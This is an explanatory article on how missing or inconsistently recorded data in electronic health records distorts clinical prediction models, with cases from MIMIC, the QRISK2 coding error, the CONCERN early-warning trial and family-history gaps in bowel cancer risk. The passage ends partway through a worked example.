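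There is less reason for confidence about other groups. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, studied Florida adults on Medicaid. Average capture was 20%, even after they excluded patients with no matching encounters. A capture rate of 30% was enough to bring the average standardised difference below 0.1, but their best model for identifying patients who reached that rate had an AUROC of only 0.77. It wrongly rejected 60% of the Hispanic patients whose records were complete enough, compared with 35% of the white patients. A study that used this model to choose its patients would therefore include too few Hispanic people.

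Lee and colleagues then retrained the model to reduce the difference between the groups. The retrained model wrongly rejected 46% of the Hispanic patients and 50% of the white patients. The gap narrowed partly because the model made more errors for white patients than before. In a separate comparison of Black and white patients, the gap also narrowed, but the model made more errors for both groups.

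Institutions also differ in how much of their patients' care they capture. Sulieman (2025) calculated a similar "loyalty score" for 426,438 people in a US research programme. The median was 0.42 using one year of records and 0.57 using seven. At seven sites (about one in nine), the median was below 0.2 even with three years of records. A model trained on all the sites together would learn from fairly complete records at some sites and very sparse ones at others.

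A hospital still has to score patients with sparse records. It could show each record's estimated completeness next to the score, so that doctors know when to ask about care elsewhere. But as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate cannot distinguish patients who are treated elsewhere from healthy patients who rarely see a doctor.

### A new record system in Boston

Data can also seem to disappear within one hospital when it changes its software. MIMIC-III is a research dataset from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used new names for the measurements. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision.

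Most researchers could not study the effect of the change because the public dataset does not contain the real dates. To protect privacy, its creators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to between 2100 and 2200. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real years. They used 181 laboratory values and vital signs from the first 24 hours of each of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit.

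A model trained on CareVue data reads heart rate from item 211. After the switch to new software, that item is empty for every patient, so the model receives no heart rates even though nurses still measure them. The values are now stored under item 220045, which the model was not trained to use.

Suppose a simple model multiplies the odds of death by 4.5 for a heart rate of 130 compared with the average of 80. If the software fills blanks with the average, patients with either heart rate get the same prediction after the switch. The same happens with blood pressure, creatinine and every other renamed item, leaving the model with almost nothing to distinguish sick patients from healthier ones.

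To try to prevent this, Nestor and colleagues grouped the items by clinical meaning. They put items 211 and 220045 in a heart rate group, and finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose in another. They converted the values in each group to the same unit and averaged them. This reduced 181 items to 68 groups, and the share of missing hourly values fell from more than 90% to 78%.

The researchers retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the next year. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting death from 2003 onwards and the largest drop from the first test year to any later one. Random forests are collections of decision trees, and LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data that change over time.

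| Model | Average AUROC, original items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, original items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The performance of models using the original items fell rapidly in 2008. Yearly retraining did not prevent this because the earlier data contained no MetaVision items. Most models were slow to recover because the old CareVue records still made up most of the training data. GRU-D, which is designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

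The new names probably caused most of the fall, because the models with grouped items used the same patients and mostly kept their performance. Other changes at the hospital in 2008 could also have contributed. The results were similar when the models predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. The random forest's largest drop on this task was 0.10 with the original items and 0.03 with grouped ones.

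Experts had to group the items by hand for this dataset, and another hospital would need its own list. Nestor and colleagues also tried an automatic method that matched items by their written descriptions. It helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but the random forest and the LSTM still performed poorly. Manual grouping can also lose information when it combines measurements such as finger-stick and laboratory glucose, which may differ in accuracy.

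Researchers often test models by dividing patients at random into a training set and a test set, which would have hidden most of the problem. Both sets would contain records from both systems, so the model would learn both names for heart rate. With the original items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when tested this way, compared with an average of 0.76 when tested on future years. With grouped items, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on the random split and 0.85 on future years.

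Several years later, researchers still rarely tested models on data from future years. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none had tested its models this way. The next version of the dataset, MIMIC-IV, makes such tests easier because it places each patient within a three-year period. But it leaves out the CareVue data, so researchers cannot use it to study the 2008 switch.

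A hospital that changes its software could detect this fault within a day by counting missing values, because the old heart rate item would suddenly be empty for every patient. Errors that affect only some patients are harder to notice.

### The QRISK2 error in SystmOne

An error of this kind affected heart-risk scores in England for about seven years. GPs use QRISK2, one of the two heart-risk formulas compared earlier, to help decide which patients to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices, and the calculator could fill in a patient's details from the record.

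GP systems store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used one called CTV3, so TPP needed a table to translate one into the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that QRISK2 had lacked some clinical codes before the company integrated it, and that translation errors had made the problem worse. The official statements confirm that there were code mapping errors but do not name the codes.

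If the table lacks one of the codes for a disease, the calculator treats patients with that code as not having it, and their scores are too low. If the table translates a harmless code into a disease, the scores are too high. MHRA (2016), the UK medicines regulator, confirmed that the errors could have raised or lowered scores.

Geddes explains in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to GP practices, that scores since 2009 might be wrong. The error occurred when the calculator took its data from the record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients at risk. The result was correct if a GP cleared the form and typed in the details. TPP found the error in April 2016 and fixed it in June, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017). In between, TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator.

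The number of patients affected is less certain. The MHRA said only that it was limited. Geddes estimated that an average SystmOne practice might need to review up to about 100 patients. NHS England told the GP magazine Pulse that as many as 260,000 patients would need a review, which is 100 times the roughly 2,600 practices that used SystmOne. The 260,000 figure is an upper estimate of how many records needed checking, not a count of wrong scores.

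Most errors were small and mattered mainly near a treatment threshold. Since 2014, national guidance has recommended offering statins to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes do not help enough. A patient with a true risk of 10.5% and a calculated risk of 9.5% could therefore miss out on treatment. NHS England asked practices to start with patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

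The new scores used current data, so GPs could not tell from them exactly who had received the wrong advice. A higher score could be due to the corrected error or to the patient being older. Statins had lowered the cholesterol, and therefore the scores, of patients already taking them. Nobody could calculate what these patients' risk would have been without treatment, and NHS England advised GPs to explain this uncertainty to them.

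TPP funded a review programme that paid practices £6.50 for each affected patient, which would come to about £1.7 million for 260,000 patients. Practices had to check the records and claim the money by 31 May 2017, and start any necessary treatment by 31 October. They also had to report how many patients they had reviewed and how many needed a consultation. NHS England does not appear to have published the totals, so the number of completed reviews and changed treatments is unknown.

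Counting missing values would probably not have revealed this error, because a lost code became a "no", as in Michigan. Comparing automatic scores with scores from manually entered data could have revealed it, because manual entry gave the right result. TPP or a group of practices could have made this comparison with a few hundred patients before the calculator was used, as long as the sample included the less common codes.

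### What data exchange had fixed by 2026

Electronic exchange can fill some of these gaps by combining records from several organisations. In the US, Epic's research database, Cosmos, pools records from hospitals that use Epic software. This helps when a patient moves between two participating hospitals. But *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, a review of research with Cosmos, notes that the database covers only care documented in Epic systems. It can also miss deaths outside hospital and lack information on whether patients took their drugs.

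Regional health information exchanges pass records between organisations that may use different software. According to *Advancing Health Information Exchange*, researchers have used data from these exchanges in a small number of machine-learning studies, for example to predict heart failure and emergency visits. Half of the studies used data from the same state, so it is hard to know how well such models would work elsewhere.

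Recent research data are still far from complete. Lee and colleagues also examined privately insured patients in Louisiana between 2022 and 2024. The EHR network held, on average, about 31% of their encounters, and it held less than half for 78% of patients. Doctors may have been able to see some of the outside records, but a model can use a diagnosis only if software has put it in the field the model reads.

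In England, record exchange also depends on staff registering patients correctly. The health minister Dalton (2025) told Parliament that the NHS was writing to around 5,261 people whom it had not invited to routine screening. Their GP registrations had not been completed correctly, so their details had never reached the screening systems. The NHS added them to the relevant programmes. Until then, the screening systems held no record of these people and so could not have detected a missing reply from them.

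Differences between GP systems also limit research. *General Practitioners* (Ahmed, 2026), a ministerial answer to a question in Parliament, reports that 402 English practices using TPP software were signed up to CPRD, the research database of GP records, in April 2026. CPRD could not use their patients' data because of technical problems, and was still working with TPP on a solution. The answer lists 2,148 contributing practices in England. If that total includes the 402, nearly a fifth of the contributing practices supplied no usable data.

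CPRD would still lack data on most people if the technical problem were solved. About 32% of UK practices have signed up, and CPRD's fees can support coverage of at most 35% of the population, so it aims for a representative sample. A sample can be enough to develop a model, but leaving out practices because of their software could make the sample less representative if those practices serve different patients or record diagnoses differently.

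More complete data can also make an existing model less accurate at first. In the earlier example, only 500 of the 2,000 patients with atrial fibrillation had a code for it in the hospital's records. Suppose the yearly risk of stroke is 5% for everyone with the disease and 1% for everyone else. A model trained on these records learns a risk of 5% for patients with the code and 1.63% for the 9,500 without it. The second figure is above 1% because 1,500 of those patients have the disease. The model predicts 180 strokes a year in total, which is the correct expected number.

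The hospital then joins an exchange, and its records show 1,800 of the cases. The model now predicts 5% for 1,800 patients and still predicts 1.63% for the other 8,200, although their true risk is 1.1%. In total, it predicts 224 strokes, but only 180 occur. It ranks patients better because it can identify more of those at high risk, but its calibration gets worse. England's planned single patient record could have the same effect on models trained on separate records. Developers can avoid the error by retraining the model on the combined records before using them for predictions.

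## Test timing and nurses' notes as predictors of death

A gap in a record can also help predict what happens to the patient. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, and nurses check those patients more often, so the number and timing of entries reflect how ill the staff think someone is. Models can learn this pattern even if their developers never intended it. The pattern sometimes predicts death better than the test results do, but it depends on working habits that a hospital can change.

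### White blood cell counts at 4 am

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, between July 2005 and July 2006. They checked how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was still alive three years after that period ended. Overall, 95.0% of the patients were alive at that point.

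About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count test, which can reveal infections and some cancers, and 92.9% of them survived. They were older than average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 45% higher than those of untested patients.

For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), simply having had the test was significantly associated with whether patients survived. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, because doctors order these at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore indicate a higher or lower risk of death, depending on the test.

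The time of a test could matter more than its result. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. The interval between tests had a similar effect. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but 95.3% for patients with a high count after a gap of at least a year.

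To compare timing with results, the researchers built two models for each test, both of which included age, sex and race. One added the test results and any "high" or "low" flags. The other added the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test. The comparison used pairs of consecutive tests and was possible for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of these, neither timing nor results improved the prediction. For 118 of the remaining 174, timing predicted survival better than the results did. That is 68% of the 174, or 56% of all 210. A model with both kinds of information was the best choice for 127 tests, so the results still added something in most cases.

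Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept each model simple, using one type of test and no data on diagnoses or drugs. Timing would probably add less to a model that already included a cancer diagnosis. Timing is also associated with death partly because most people tested at 4 am are inpatients, although adjusting for this did not remove the association. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day.

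### Predicting death from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict without any test results. They used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their model had only basic details about the patient and the admission, and the list of charges from the first day. The list could show, for example, that a doctor ordered two troponin tests, which detect heart damage, but not the results.

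The table compares its AUROCs with the best published results from a model that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results:

| Outcome | Charges from the first day | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record model came from two other hospitals and had 24 hours of data. The charges covered only the calendar day of admission, which was half an hour for someone who arrived at 11:30 pm. Charges also indirectly reflect test results, since a doctor who prescribes a heart drug has often seen an abnormal test. Even so, the model without measurements came fairly close to the full-record model.

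Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe such models as looking over clinicians' shoulders. In their example, a doctor orders a test because they suspect a dangerous condition. The test comes back normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because of the order. The researchers argue that a model should clearly outperform one based on clinicians' actions before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

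### A sepsis model before and after the doctor acts

The Massachusetts sepsis model described earlier did worse when researchers counted only predictions made before a lactate order. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, had found a much larger drop in the performance of an older sepsis model from Epic, a weighted formula whose inputs included antibiotics. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

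The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted all predictions up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after the first of these orders, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Among the remaining predictions, only 5% of the model's alerts were correct, and it caught 20% of the sepsis cases.

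Some of this drop occurs because less data of every kind is available earlier in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests that it also relied on the orders themselves.

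### How CONCERN turns charting into a risk score

CONCERN, an early-warning system from Columbia University and partner hospitals, deliberately uses staff behaviour as a warning sign. Nurses may notice that a patient has become pale or slightly confused before any vital sign changes. They then check the patient more often and write more in the record, but colleagues rarely read those comments. CONCERN is meant to show the whole team that nurses are worried, without asking the nurses to fill in another form.

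Most early-warning scores use abnormal vital signs. CONCERN instead counts how often nurses record them, so a heart rate of 70 and one of 140 each count as one entry. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, describe the second version of the model, which works as follows:

1. The software collects the nurses' entries from the previous 12 hours, with their times.
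2. It counts 15 kinds of entry. Five are measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and five are written comments on those measurements. Two more record whether a nurse took all five measurements together or only one. The last three are a drug given as needed, a scheduled drug withheld, and a nursing note.
3. It separates entries made at common times from those made at uncommon times, which turns the 15 counts into 30 inputs.
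4. It searches the notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern.
5. It adds the month, weekday, hour and time into the stay, along with details such as the patient's location in the hospital.
6. A formula combines the inputs into a score, which staff see as green, yellow or red.

According to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025), measuring a patient's breathing rate every two hours or taking vital signs in the middle of the night would suggest concern on an ordinary ward. Withholding a scheduled drug would also suggest concern, because nurses often do this when a patient is unstable. The early warning system updates its score every hour.

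Some inputs make sense only to people who know clinical work. Comments on oxygen levels were a strong predictor of death. Nurses explained that they write these comments when they have to keep increasing a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at a normal level. The patient would therefore appear stable in a model that used only the reading.

Rossetti and colleagues tested the CONCERN model on stored records from two hospital systems. They counted death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency team call and an unplanned transfer to intensive care as deterioration. At any given time, patients with a red score were about 13 times as likely to deteriorate as those with a green one. When they put CONCERN in one formula with two standard vital-sign scores, MEWS and NEWS, a high CONCERN score multiplied the risk by 6.69, a high MEWS score by 1.74 and a high NEWS score by 1.59. This comparison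 somewhat favours CONCERN, because the model relies on signs of staff worry, and worried staff also decide on emergency calls and transfers.

The often-repeated claim that CONCERN gives a warning 42 hours earlier comes from the same study. It rests on a likelihood ratio:

L(x, h) = P(score x | event in h hours) / P(score x | no event in h hours)

If 6% of patients who will deteriorate in 48 hours have a red score now, compared with 1% of other patients, the ratio is 6. A red CONCERN score had about the same ratio 48 hours before an event as a high MEWS or NEWS score had 6 hours before. The 42-hour figure is the difference between those two times and does not mean that each patient's score turns red 42 hours before another system would react.

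### The randomised trial

CONCERN then went through a year-long randomised trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. Researchers assigned whole hospital units to the system or to usual care, because nurses and doctors on one ward could hardly use it for some patients and ignore it for others. The trial took place in 74 units in two health systems, according to NEJM Journal Watch. It included 60,893 hospital stays, with 33,024 in the CONCERN group and 27,869 in the usual-care group. Patient Safety Solutions reports these adjusted results, all of them statistically significant:

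| Outcome | Change with CONCERN | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 35.6% lower risk | 0.64 |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk | 1.25 |

A ratio of 0.91 would normally mean a 9% shorter stay, so the 11.2% figure probably comes from a different calculation. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a reduction of more than half a day.

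In the CONCERN group, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. About 180 patients died during the CONCERN group's 33,024 stays, whereas usual care would have led to about 310 deaths. The adjusted ratio of 0.64 implies a slightly smaller benefit than the ratio of the raw death rates, which is 0.58.

More transfers to intensive care fit the system's purpose, which is to get help to patients sooner, even though they may look like a bad result. Two later analyses seem to support this. Columbia University's project website, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, describes 54 patients with sepsis whose score rose before an unplanned transfer. Those transferred sooner after the rise were less likely to die, and none of those transferred more than 36 hours later survived. In the other analysis, which covered 1,013 stays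 with an unplanned transfer, patients from CONCERN units died less often than patients from usual-care units.

Both analyses are much weaker evidence than the trial itself. If CONCERN leads doctors to transfer patients who are less ill, the death rate among transferred patients falls even if nobody's outcome improves. Suppose 20 of 100 transferred patients die. Adding 25 patients who would have survived anyway lowers the rate from 20% to 16%. This effect cannot explain the lower death rate among all patients in the CONCERN group.

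The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it tested the score, the display and the training together. It does not show how much of the reduction in deaths came from using charting patterns. A display of the same design based on vital signs might also have helped, for example by encouraging doctors and nurses to talk more.

### The curse of knowing

*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) explains why signals of this kind can disappear once people use them, a problem it calls the "curse of knowing". GPs often do not measure cholesterol in patients who seem to be at low risk of heart disease. A model trained on their records learns to associate a missing cholesterol value with low risk, perhaps lower than for any measured value. When the GPs start using the model and learn that cholesterol affects its predictions, they measure it in more patients.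 The patients who still have no measurement then differ from those in the training records, so the model's estimate for them is out of date.

A hospital can cause the same problem by changing its testing policy. Suppose that doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and that 60 of those 200 die. Of the 800 untested patients, 16 die. A model that uses only the presence of the test learns a risk of 30% for tested patients and 2% for untested ones. To save money, the hospital then cuts testing by half, and 100 patients whom doctors would previously have tested go without. They are as ill as the 100 who still get the test, so 30 of them die:

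| Patients | Number | Deaths | True death rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, old policy | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Untested, old policy | 800 | 16 | 2% | 2% |
| Tested, new policy | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Untested, new policy | 900 | 46 | 5.1% | 2% |

The model still predicts a 2% risk of death for untested patients, although 5.1% of them now die. In total, it predicts 48 deaths instead of 76. Its AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.66, even though the patients are as ill as before and no software has failed.

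Doctors would probably stop testing the patients they were least worried about, rather than drop tests at random. If they stopped testing 100 such patients, perhaps only 10 of those would die. The death rate would then be 2.9% among untested patients and 50% among tested ones. The AUROC would hardly fall, to 0.80, but the model would still predict only 48 deaths. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could miss this underestimate. More testing would make the model predict too many deaths. If the hospital tested everyone on admission, the model would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 30% and predict 300 deaths.

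Groenwold simulated such changes with 20,000 artificial patients, about a third of whom had the outcome. The outcome depended on one value that staff could record and another that they never recorded. Staff were more likely to measure the first value in patients for whom either was high. The model used the recorded value and an input that marked it as missing. The table shows how it did on 20,000 new patients under four recording habits:

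| Who gets measured in use | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of patients as in development | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| No one | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

As long as recording habits stayed the same, the model did better than one with complete data, which had an AUROC of 0.663, because the gaps contained information about the value that nobody recorded. When staff measured everyone, predictions became too high because the model had learned from measured patients, who were sicker than average. When the gaps became random, the AUROC fell close to 0.5. The exact figures depend on the invented data, but the advantage and the risk both come from the link between staff decisions and the patient's unrecorded condition.

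How likely doctors are to change their habits depends on what they know about the model. Groenwold expects less change if the software flags patients automatically and doctors do not know its inputs. A paper score chart lists the inputs, so doctors are more likely to measure them. Hospitals that hid a model's inputs to limit this change would also make it harder for doctors to judge when the model is wrong.

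Doctors' ordering habits also change for reasons unrelated to a model. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a Belgian study of bloodstream infections, found that doctors rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of its inputs, after 2017. From then on the input was mostly missing, whatever the patient's condition.

### Results at other hospitals

If recording habits differ between hospitals, a model that relies on them should do worse when it moves. The evidence is mixed. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, trained neural networks on US intensive care records with and without inputs that marked which values were missing. They tested the sepsis models on a different hospital system from the one that supplied the training data:

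| Prediction | AUROC with missingness inputs | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Stay longer or shorter than three days | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Sepsis, from the complete record | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Sepsis, every hour | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The missingness inputs helped in the first three tasks, even at the second hospital system. But those models used the patient's complete intensive care record, which for sepsis included tests staff ordered after recognising the illness. In the hourly task, which is closer to real use, the models had only the data up to that hour. The difference there was 0.009, small enough to be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the inputs no longer helped. They led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms.

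The sepsis data came from a 2019 competition whose organisers also ran a harder test, scoring the entries on a third hospital system whose data no competitor had seen. Scores dropped substantially there, and Singh and colleagues note that they dropped more for models with elaborate inputs about missing data than for models with simple ones or none.

A newer test of nurses' charting had more encouraging results. In *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind CONCERN to data from 208 US hospitals. They trained a model on some hospitals and tested it on the others, and it met the baseline they had set at 94% of the test hospitals.

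However, that baseline was low, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.10. This roughly means that 10% of alarms were correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. The measure also rises with the share of patients who deteriorate, so hospitals with sicker patients could reach 0.10 more easily. Training on data from many hospitals probably also helped, because a model cannot then rely on the habits of a single hospital.

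By contrast, a 2026 study by Yamamoto and colleagues linked inputs about the recording process to a larger shift between two large US intensive care databases when predicting sepsis deaths. This description comes from the study's title, as listed in the references of *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026). The Toronto study showed that a larger shift does not always make predictions worse, but a hospital should still test a model that uses these inputs on its own patients before using it.

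### When charting duties change

CONCERN may be especially sensitive to changes in charting rules, because its developers treat entries beyond the required minimum as a sign that nurses are worried. Suppose a ward requires vital signs every four hours, or three sets in 12 hours, and worried nurses record six. The ward then reduces the requirement to every six hours, or two sets, and worried nurses now record four. Four sets would be close to normal under the old rule, so a model trained on the earlier records could miss these patients. If the ward instead installed monitors that filed readings every hour, every patient would have 12 sets and could appear to be in danger.

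No published study appears to have measured CONCERN's accuracy before and after a hospital cut its charting duties. But in the original data, the number of entries per patient differed widely between the two hospital systems. One had 698 million data points for 123,981 patients, or about 5,600 each, and the other had 192 million for 188,512 patients, or about 1,000 each. Rossetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' different EHRs. The project has since developed a set of tools to help new hospitals recalibrate the model.

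The question matters in practice because hospitals want nurses to spend less time at the computer. CONCERN's developers have also called for less low-value data entry, in an article listed by Columbia University. Removing a required form that nobody uses might make the remaining entries more informative, but the model would need retraining. Software that drafts nursing notes could weaken the link between a note and a nurse's concern.

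CONCERN's own scores could also affect the counts. A red score may lead nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra entries could keep the score red after the patient has improved. Nurses who know how the system works could also chart more to get a doctor's attention. The trial is somewhat reassuring because the benefits appeared while staff could see the scores, but it lasted only a year, and habits could change over time.

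### Clinical knowledge or repeated suspicion

Researchers disagree about whether predictions based on staff behaviour are useful. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues doubt that it helps to tell doctors what they already suspect. Rossetti and colleagues regard the same behaviour as expert knowledge that hospitals fail to use. Much depends on whether the person who receives the alert already has the suspicion. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture gains little from a sepsis alert about that patient. But if a nurse is worried at 3 am and the responsible doctor does not know, alerting the doctor could save hours.

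Evidence also suggests that staff behaviour contains information that vital signs lack. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 63,285 intensive care admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. MEWS, a score based on vital signs and alertness, had an AUROC of 0.67, as did a model based on how often nurses recorded observations. A model that combined the two reached 0.71, and 26% of its alarms were correct, compared with 12% for MEWS and 19% for the recording-frequency model. The comparison with MEWS is a little unfair because it is a fixed score, while the researchers trained the other two models on these data. But adding the components of MEWS also improved on recording frequency alone, so neither source was redundant.

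*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports a similar result for pager messages between hospital staff. A model that used only these messages did worse than Epic's general deterioration score, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

The strongest evidence for using such signals is the CONCERN trial, because it measured deaths rather than AUROC. Some models that learn from staff behaviour can still fail. The older Epic sepsis model relied on similar information, but the predictions it made before clinicians acted did not distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. A hospital can check its own software the same way by evaluating only the predictions made before anyone ordered a test or treatment for the condition.

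Both kinds of system still have trouble with patients whom staff overlook. These patients have few tests and notes, so a model that treats a lack of records as a good sign will give them a low risk. Vital signs offer some protection, because a model can use an abnormal reading even if the nurse who recorded it was not concerned. This is a good reason to combine the two sources, as Wan and colleagues did, and to keep the measurements that a hospital requires for every patient.

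Hospitals could also ask nurses whether they are worried. Some early-warning scores in the Netherlands include the answer, but Rossetti and colleagues object that asking adds to nurses' paperwork. Charting rules would affect a direct answer less than they affect a count of entries, and a nurse could report worry about a patient with no unusual entries. A trial comparing CONCERN with a one-question form would show whether CONCERN, the more complicated method, saves more lives.

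## Unrecorded family history and ethnicity

Staff record less information, and sometimes less accurate information, about some groups of patients than about others. A model that treats all records as equally reliable can make larger errors for the groups with poorer records. To find those errors, a hospital needs to know which group each patient belongs to, but many records lack that information.

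### Why some groups have poorer records

Some gaps arise before a patient reaches a clinic. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* gives the example of people who have no check-up results because their insurance does not cover a yearly check-up. Medical guidelines can also cause gaps. Researchers long studied heart disease mainly in men and skin cancer mainly in people with white skin, and doctors who follow the resulting guidelines may not order the relevant tests for other patients.

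*Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes causes inside hospitals. Night staff may skip a blood sugar test for a sleeping patient who speaks no English, because they would also have to find an interpreter. The paper cites a study of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in which staff measured blood sugar 8% more often in English speakers than in other patients. But they also measured it 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in equally ill white patients, so disadvantaged groups do not always have fewer measurements.

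Other values are recorded but wrong. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in people with dark skin, and these patients then get too little treatment.

### Family history and bowel cancer

People with a close relative who had colorectal (bowel) cancer have a higher risk of the disease, and doctors often screen them earlier or more frequently. Doctors learn about family history mostly by asking, so it can go unrecorded if the doctor doesn't ask or the patient doesn't know. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined gaps in recorded family history by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language at two large US health systems.

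*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested how this affects predictions. It used data from a study that recruited people in 12 southeastern US states between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres. The sample had 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 without bowel cancer, of whom 69.1% were Black and 30.9% white. Participants reported their family history in a survey, so the data show what patients knew and reported, rather than what hospital staff wrote down.

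| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of bowel cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed bowel cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for family history, adjusted for age | 0.98 | 1.74 |

Black participants reported less family history even though they developed more cancer, which suggests that some of their family histories were missing. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and made no difference among Black participants.

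The researchers then built two models of ten-year risk. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-blind model gave family history the same weight for everyone. The race-adjusted model added an input for being Black and allowed family history to have a different weight for Black participants. The table shows how each model multiplied the odds of cancer, compared with a white participant who was otherwise the same and reported no family history:

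| Participant | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1 | 1 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model's weight of 1.26 for family history is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. Both models count people who answered "don't know" as having no reported history.

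Zink and colleagues tested the models on a held-out half of the sample. Adjusting for race hardly changed how well the models ranked patients. The AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among white participants. Calibration improved more clearly. The race-blind model predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for white participants, and the adjusted model reduced both errors.

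Adjusting for race changed who counted as high-risk. When the researchers flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged by the race-blind model were Black, compared with 74.4% for the race-adjusted model. The share was also higher with the race-adjusted model when they flagged only the top quarter, tenth or hundredth. The researchers used stored data, so the study does not show whether the change would have led to more screening or fewer deaths.

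### How unrecorded history lowers predicted risk

Suppose that in each of two groups of 10,000 patients, 2,000 have a relative with bowel cancer and a 5% risk of getting it themselves, and the other 8,000 have a 1% risk. Each group will therefore have 180 cancers. Staff record every family history in group A but only half of them in group B.

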